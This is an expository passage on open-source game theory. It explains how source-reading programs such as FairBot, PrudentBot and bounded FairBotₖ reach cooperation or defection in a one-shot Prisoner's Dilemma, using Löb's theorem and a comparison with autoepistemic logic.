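The programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each program therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. However, each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. An early solution, called CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two identical CliqueBots cooperate, but two whose code differs trivially defect against each other.

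*FairBot* cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. When two FairBots meet, let a be "the first cooperates" and b be "the second cooperates". Their code makes a equivalent to □b, and b equivalent to □a. Two outcomes look consistent with these equivalences. Either PA proves both a and b and both programs cooperate, or it proves neither and both defect.

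Löb's theorem decides between them. PA can prove each of these lines:

1. □a → b and □b → a, from the code of the two programs.
2. (□a ∧ □b) → (a ∧ b), from line 1.
3. □(a ∧ b) → (□a ∧ □b), since a proof of a conjunction gives a proof of each part.
4. □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b), from lines 2 and 3.
5. a ∧ b, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished draft. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and such a proof exists, so neither has to assume cooperation.

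Line 4 is the self-trust premise for a ∧ b. PA can prove it because the programs' code makes them cooperate if a proof of cooperation exists, so such a proof would make itself true. PA cannot prove a self-trust premise by appealing to its own reliability, but checking the code does not require PA to trust itself.

The two programs need not use the same theory. One FairBot might search for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other in PA plus the axiom that it is inconsistent. They still cooperate, because the proof in PA is also a proof in both theories.

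FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a wasted opportunity. Their *PrudentBot* therefore cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. For this second proof it may use the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot prove that FairBot defects without assuming its own consistency. With this extra axiom, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against the program that cooperates with everyone.

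### The same programs as believers

To compare this with autoepistemic logic, replace □ with L and take {a ↔ Lb, b ↔ La} as premises. One belief operator is enough because both FairBots rely on the same theory. These results follow from the definitions:

- If T contains neither a nor b, the agent assumes ¬La and ¬Lb and derives ¬a and ¬b. This gives E({¬a, ¬b}), mutual defection.
- If T contains both, it assumes La and Lb and derives a and b. This gives E({a, b}), mutual cooperation.
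- If T contains a but not b, the agent assumes ¬Lb and derives ¬a, so T is not an expansion. T cannot contain only b, for the same reason.

Both expansions are moderately grounded, because every stable set that contains the premises contains either both a and b or both ¬a and ¬b.

Only the mutual-defection expansion, E({¬a, ¬b}), is strongly grounded. In the form the definition requires, the premises are Lb → a, La → b, ¬Lb → ¬a and ¬La → ¬b. For E({¬a, ¬b}), the last two premises are generating, and the assumptions ¬La and ¬Lb give ¬a and ¬b at stage 0. For E({a, b}), only the first two are generating. The agent needs b to derive a, and a to derive b, so it can derive neither.

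The well-founded construction gives the same result. The agent supposes that the world where both defect is possible. This makes La and Lb false, so the premises are true in that world and false in the other three. Denecker and colleagues reason the same way about the simpler premise Lp ↔ q, where nothing supports p, so q is false.

So the strongly grounded agent predicts defection for the same reason that James's passengers stay in their seats. It notices that it has no grounds to expect cooperation, and under these premises that implies there will be none. PA cannot reason this way, because it never proves that a sentence is unprovable. If we give the agent a Löb sentence for a ∧ b as a further premise, mutual defection is no longer an expansion, which leaves only cooperation.

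### When the search has to stop

FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs, so a computer could never finish a search that fails. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studied a version, FairBotₖ, that considers only proofs of at most about k symbols. Two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other and neither has an instruction to cooperate without a proof. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, every one either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

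Let □ₙp mean that p has a proof of at most n symbols, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Critch proved that if the theory proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The limit f(k) must grow fast enough to leave room for the theory's proofs about its own proofs. For an efficient proof system, any f(k) that grows faster than log k is enough.

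The argument uses a second limit, g(k), which grows faster than log k but more slowly than f(k), and a Löb sentence for each k:

ψ(k) ↔ (□_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k)).

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof within the limit g(k). The theory can extend it to a proof of □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k), and can also prove that the original proof exists. Together these give a proof of p(k), which for large k is within the limit f(k).
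2. By the self-trust premise, p(k) is then true. So if ψ(k) has a proof within the limit g(k), p(k) is true. This is equivalent to ψ(k), so the theory has proved ψ(k) for all large k.
3. That proof has a fixed length and covers every large k at once. Applying it to a particular k adds only about as many symbols as it takes to write k, which is roughly log k. For large k the result is within the limit g(k), so p(k) follows from line 2.

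For two copies of FairBotₖ, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate. A proof of p(k) within the search limit would make them cooperate, and this can be proved in the theory from their code. Critch extended the result to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other cooperates, as long as their search limits are large enough and increase suitably with the length of the opponent's code. The programs can differ in every other respect.

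Critch also considers two FairBots that run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither answer causes the other, but the answers depend on each other logically. FairBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it, so no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates, and neither FairBot would do better by printing "defect".

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, apply the idea to institutions whose policies and staff would make them cooperate if they knew the other side would cooperate. They conjecture that Löb's theorem can be proved without a Löb sentence, using a proof that refers to itself as a whole. Such a proof would suggest a more direct argument that institutions could use.

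*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) makes these results more rigorous. Critch had expected the length of a proof that another proof exists to grow in proportion to the length of the original. The paper proves that, for a specific version of PA, this length grows at most polynomially, which is enough for the theorem. It also verifies the cooperation result in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

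Their result gives no explicit threshold for k. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists the threshold's size as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak proof system, where one could tabulate the smallest k at which cooperation appears. He also describes an alternative in which each program runs the other's code and responds to what it does. To keep the programs from simulating each other forever, each one skips the simulation a small fraction of the time and acts without checking the other, which FairBot never does.

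### Suspicion that proves itself

Löb's theorem can lead to bad outcomes as well as good ones. Suppose two programs each cooperate unless they prove that the other will defect. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by the same five-line argument, PA proves that they do. This happens even though such a program seems friendlier than FairBot, because it cooperates by default.

Duclaux and colleagues explain the symmetry by swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the programs and their proofs. Every proof remains a proof of the same length, so the choices in the outcome are swapped too. They use this to settle how FairBotₖ plays against its mirror image, a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. A program and its mirror image must make opposite choices, and FairBotₖ never cooperates with a defector, so FairBotₖ defects and its mirror image cooperates, for every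 k. Neither finds the proof it searches for, and each falls back on its default.

They also corrected an example in which Critch, Dennis and Russell said that a program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. The program defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Let d be "this program defects" and q be "its opponent defects", so that d ↔ □(¬d → q). Any proof of d is easy to turn into a proof of ¬d → q, because the conditional is true whenever d is. So □d implies □(¬d → q), which implies d. By Löb's theorem, PA proves d. With a large enough search limit, the program defects against every opponent, including one that always cooperates.

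The table compares these outcomes with the strongly grounded expansions of the same equations, again with L in place of □.

| Programs | Provability | Strongly grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Two FairBots | both cooperate | both defect |
| Two mirror images of FairBot | both defect | both cooperate |
| FairBot and its mirror image | FairBot defects, the other cooperates | two expansions: both cooperate, or both defect |
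| The program that defects on proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", against one that always cooperates | the first defects | both cooperate |

When both programs are of the same type, provability gives the outcome they try to prove, and strong grounding gives their default. The last row follows the same pattern, and there strong grounding matches the example that Duclaux and colleagues corrected.

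FairBot and its mirror image do not fit the pattern, because Stalnaker's third condition requires the agent to believe ¬Lφ for every φ it does not believe. If the agent does not believe that FairBot will defect, it can infer that the mirror image will cooperate, and so that FairBot will cooperate too. If it does not believe that the mirror image will cooperate, it can infer that FairBot will defect, and so that the mirror image will too. The actual programs cannot make these inferences, because neither can prove within its limit that the other's search will fail.
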